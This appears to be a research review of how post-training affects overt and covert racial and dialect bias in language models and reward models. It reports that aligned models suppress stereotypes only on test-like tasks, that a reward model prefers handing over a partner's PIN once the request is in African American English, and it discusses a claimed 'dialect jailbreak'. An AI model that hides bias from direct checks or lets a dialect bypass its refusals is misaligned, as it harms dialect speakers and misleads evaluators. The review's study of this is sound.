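Hofmann and colleagues found the widest gap between overt and covert stereotypes in models trained with human feedback, but they did not compare those models with their base versions. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for Llama 3 in *Aligned but Blind*, where they call the post-trained version "aligned".

The 9,232 prompts relied on the ambiguity of "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or races. In an implicit prompt, the model had to write "black" after one of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and "white" after the other. In an explicit prompt, it had to state how much it agreed that black was more related to one of the words and white to the other. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives or words for innocence and guilt. The bias score was the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word.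 An unbiased model would score about 50% on implicit prompts and close to 0% on explicit ones.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The post-trained model's implicit bias was 38.5% on prompts that used names such as DeShawn and Jake, and 93.6% on prompts with an instruction to consider black and white purely as colours.

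Sun and colleagues then looked inside the 8-billion-parameter version. They copied the hidden states of "black" and "white" into a placeholder in a second prompt, which asked whether the placeholder referred to race or colour. Their *race-blind score* was

r_blind = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

where ΔP is the change in an answer's probability caused by the copied state, averaged over the layers it came from. A positive score means the hidden state favours colour, and a negative one means it favours race.

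| Words in the original prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Names associated with race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

The base model's states favoured neither meaning strongly. In the aligned model, the states for the ambiguous words were almost exactly like those for colour words, while the states for names strongly favoured race. In a second method, the model describes its own hidden states in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

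### Adding race back

If bias increased because the model had stopped representing race, restoring that representation should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. This lowered implicit bias in the aligned 8-billion-parameter model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing states in layers 5 to 14 worked well, while replacing them only after layer 18 had little or no effect.

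They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial. The table includes the share of replies that didn't clearly answer the question and the results for BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social stereotypes.

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
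| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 42.4% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Fine-tuning the early layers reduced bias on every test with little loss of clear answers. This is unusual because the fine-tuning added information about race, while most methods for reducing bias try to remove it.

### Testing the safety explanation

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training teaches a model to be careful about race, but that this safety behaviour isn't triggered when the model reads "black" as a colour. Their experiments support the claim about colour better than the claim about safety, because they didn't measure a safety mechanism directly.

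Associations with the colour black could explain much of the result. Many revolvers are black, and English uses "black" to describe grief and wrongdoing. The aligned model's score barely changed when the prompt said to treat the words purely as colours. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is reasonable for assessing harm, but it can't separate racial stereotypes from colour symbolism. Adding race might therefore have lowered the score by changing the word's meaning, without activating any safety behaviour.

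The score of 38.5% for names is better evidence of learned caution. If post-training had left racial stereotypes unchanged, the score should have been above 50%. The lower score suggests that the model avoids linking Black names with negative words.

Some of the increase in implicit bias may also come from the model answering more consistently. Each recorded answer was the model's most likely output, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every answer once the model had learned to follow the instructions. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers would show whether the preference itself had grown.

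The internal results also support the explanation less well than the behaviour does. Explicit bias fell to 8.1% in the larger model, but the race-blind scores come from the smaller one, which still had an explicit bias of 61.1% after post-training. On explicit prompts with the plain words "black" and "white", the smaller model's hidden states favoured race slightly less after post-training than they did in the base model.

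The interventions need further controls. Random disruption would also push implicit bias towards 50%, so a control should test whether hidden states from an unrelated phrase, such as "Chess: black and white", produce a similar fall to the 71.2% observed. Disruption is less likely to explain the fine-tuning results, because explicit bias also fell sharply. But some of the fine-tuning examples described unequal treatment at work, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to interpret the words as racial.

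For a more direct test, researchers could find a direction that separates requests the model handles cautiously from ordinary ones, then remove that direction while adding the race-related hidden states. If bias returned to about 97%, the safety explanation would be right. If it stayed near 71%, the change of meaning would be enough to explain the drop.

### From racial words to dialect

The explanation doesn't automatically apply to African American English. The model can misinterpret "black" because the word has two meanings, but "Imma stay in my room" has no such ambiguity, and the model would have to infer the writer's race from it. For the explanation to apply, an aligned model would have to represent race less strongly than its base version when processing the dialect, and strengthening that representation would have to weaken the stereotypes.

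The second prediction could easily fail, because if the stereotypes already depend on a representation of Black people, strengthening that representation might make them worse. An experiment could test this by adding a race direction computed from names while the model reads matched tweets, and either result would be informative.

Naming the dialect in the prompt is a rough behavioural version of this test. If a safety mechanism started whenever the model detected the dialect, naming it should reduce bias in any prompt format. In Kondapally and colleagues' experiments, however, naming the dialect increased bias in two of the models when they compared tweets side by side.

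*The Dialect Tax* provides limited internal evidence. Similarity between matched texts dropped near the output in both base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training did not erase the difference between the varieties. This doesn't show whether the models represent race.

### Reward models and replies in dialect

Reward models could introduce their own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. They used rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, first changing the grammar, then changing the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

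All 17 models agreed less often with the original choices after translation into African American English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A model correctly preferred a refusal when the request and replies were in standard English, but preferred the reply that gave a PIN when they were in African American English.

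The reward models also gave lower scores to replies translated into African American English than to the Standard American English versions, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. All 17 models scored the standard reply higher even when the prompt was in African American English, with effects of 0.34 to 0.85, so they were not favouring replies that matched the user's dialect. A language model trained with these scores would learn to answer in Standard American English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

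The results were much less uniform for 2,365 pairs of texts written and translated by people, most of them tweets. Six models significantly preferred the standard versions, nine preferred African American English, and two had no significant preference. Mire and colleagues note that these texts had no prompts and were unlike the replies that reward models usually score. Some of the penalty for the rule-based translations may be for awkward text, since speakers of the dialect had rated the spelling rules' output as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5).

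### Why another test found changing preferences

*The Dialect Tax* tested ten other reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It kept the correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the reasoning problem before it. The gap was

Δr = r(standard problem, answer) − r(African American English problem, answer)

Averaged over the models, Δr was +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. All the effects were small, and the one for mathematics was not statistically significant. Five models significantly favoured Standard American English overall, three favoured African American English, and two showed no significant preference. Two of the models shared a developer and an architecture, but the one that started from the base version of Llama 8B had a gap of +0.41, while the one that started from the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19.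 A reward model's preference may therefore depend on earlier post-training.

These findings don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because the two studies changed different parts of the conversation. One measured how reward models score a reply written in the dialect, and the other measured how they score the same reply when addressed to someone who uses the dialect. The studies also used different models and types of text.

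Preference training depends on differences in score between replies to the same prompt, so a penalty that applies equally to every reply teaches the model nothing. Suppose that two replies to a standard prompt score 3 and 1, and that writing the prompt in African American English lowers both scores by 1. The difference is still 2. A gap in Δr would therefore affect training only if the user's dialect changed some replies' scores more than others. The preference for standard replies can affect training because it is a difference between replies to the same prompt.

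*The Dialect Tax* also used reward models to score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The average gap for African American English was 0.50 points. This suggests that reward models don't simply penalise dialect words wherever they appear. But the two lists differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect. Comparing matched pairs such as "workin" and "working" would be fairer.

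### Preference training and covert stereotypes

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference training changes stereotypes about dialect speakers, which is a separate question from which dialect the training rewards. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, mostly on a public dataset about helpful and harmless replies, then applied matched guise probing with the same pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used.

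Before this training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and more neutral traits with Standard American English. None of the methods changed that pattern much. Training for longer, using other preference datasets or starting from Mistral 7B didn't remove the covert associations either. Associations with explicit racial labels changed more easily.

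After DPO, Llama 3's association scores for traits rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Because the scores are logarithms of probability ratios, this means a typical trait became about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to Standard American English. Nearly all the traits moved by a similar amount, so their order hardly changed. So the model became more likely to produce any of these adjectives after African American English, but its stereotype did not change much.

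The average change was only 0.053 when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes biases more rigid. That is possible, but a smaller shared shift doesn't show that the stereotype itself was harder to change.

They also used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 preference examples into African American English, in case the models had seen too little of it. The overall pattern remained after training on these examples. This makes it less likely that more exposure to the dialect would be enough to remove the pattern, although the translations were synthetic and the examples did not target stereotypes about its speakers.

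Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had much more post-training, and its covert associations depended less on how favourable a trait was. This suggests that extensive post-training can weaken a covert stereotype, even though the smaller training runs by Barnhart and colleagues did not. Almost all the Meta model's scores were below zero, which the researchers interpret as a new bias towards Standard American English. However, a model that became less likely to produce any adjective after a dialect text would have the same scores.

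### Stated identities and dialect cues

If safety behaviour depends mainly on labels, a model should treat a user who says "I'm Black" differently from one who writes in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested this by asking two post-trained models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English, without stating an identity.

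Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence, without refusing outright, 630 times when the user was described as Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in Standard American English with no stated identity. The main difference was therefore the effect of stating an identity, and the dialect did not make Gemma more compliant than Standard American English did. The study nevertheless calls the gap between the first two figures a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypasses the model's safety filters.

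It is also unclear how many of these failures involved safety. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest included requests for the full prompt, a natural response to an unfinished sentence. The racial label still affected how often the failures happened, which supports the idea that models respond differently to labels and dialect. But without base models for comparison, the results cannot show that post-training caused the difference.

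*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-trained models suppressed stereotypes on tasks that resembled bias tests but expressed them on others. Grok-4.1, which rarely refused, gave stereotyped answers on all the tasks. The models come from different companies, so differences in pre-training may also have contributed to this contrast.

### Removed or kept out of direct answers

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow one association through a single model's checkpoints. For a dropped g, they could calculate J (the score from the proposed experiment with invented endings) for "workin" and "working" at each checkpoint. Because J compares two adjectives, a shift that affects both equally, such as the one in Barnhart and colleagues' results, cancels out. They would then ask the model directly whether people who write "workin" are careless, and check whether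 its hidden states still contain a signal that can change J.

| Effect of post-training | Direct question | Indirect measure J | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association removed | No penalty | No penalty | Absent or no longer linked to carelessness |
| Kept out of direct answers | No penalty | Penalty remains | Still affects J |
| Suppressed in both measures | No penalty | No penalty | Present, but blocked later in the model |

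An association could also move to another trait or task, so the test should cover several traits and tasks. A fall in J alone does not prove that the association is gone, because post-training could have blocked the signal only in prompts of that form.

Patching between checkpoints could show where the change happened. The base and aligned versions have the same architecture, so researchers could copy the difference between the hidden states for "workin" and "working" from the base model into the aligned one. If this restored the penalty, the aligned model's later layers could still turn the signal into a judgement, and post-training would have changed how the earlier layers produce it. If it didn't, the aligned model might have stopped using the signal, or its hidden states might have changed too much for the copied difference to work. Copying a signal that both versions should share, such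 as one for whether a sentence is positive, would distinguish these two cases.

For the last comparison, researchers could briefly fine-tune the aligned model on conventionally spelled text with no mention of spelling, dialect or careless writers. If the penalty for "workin" came back, post-training must have left the association in place, because the model could not have relearned it from this text.
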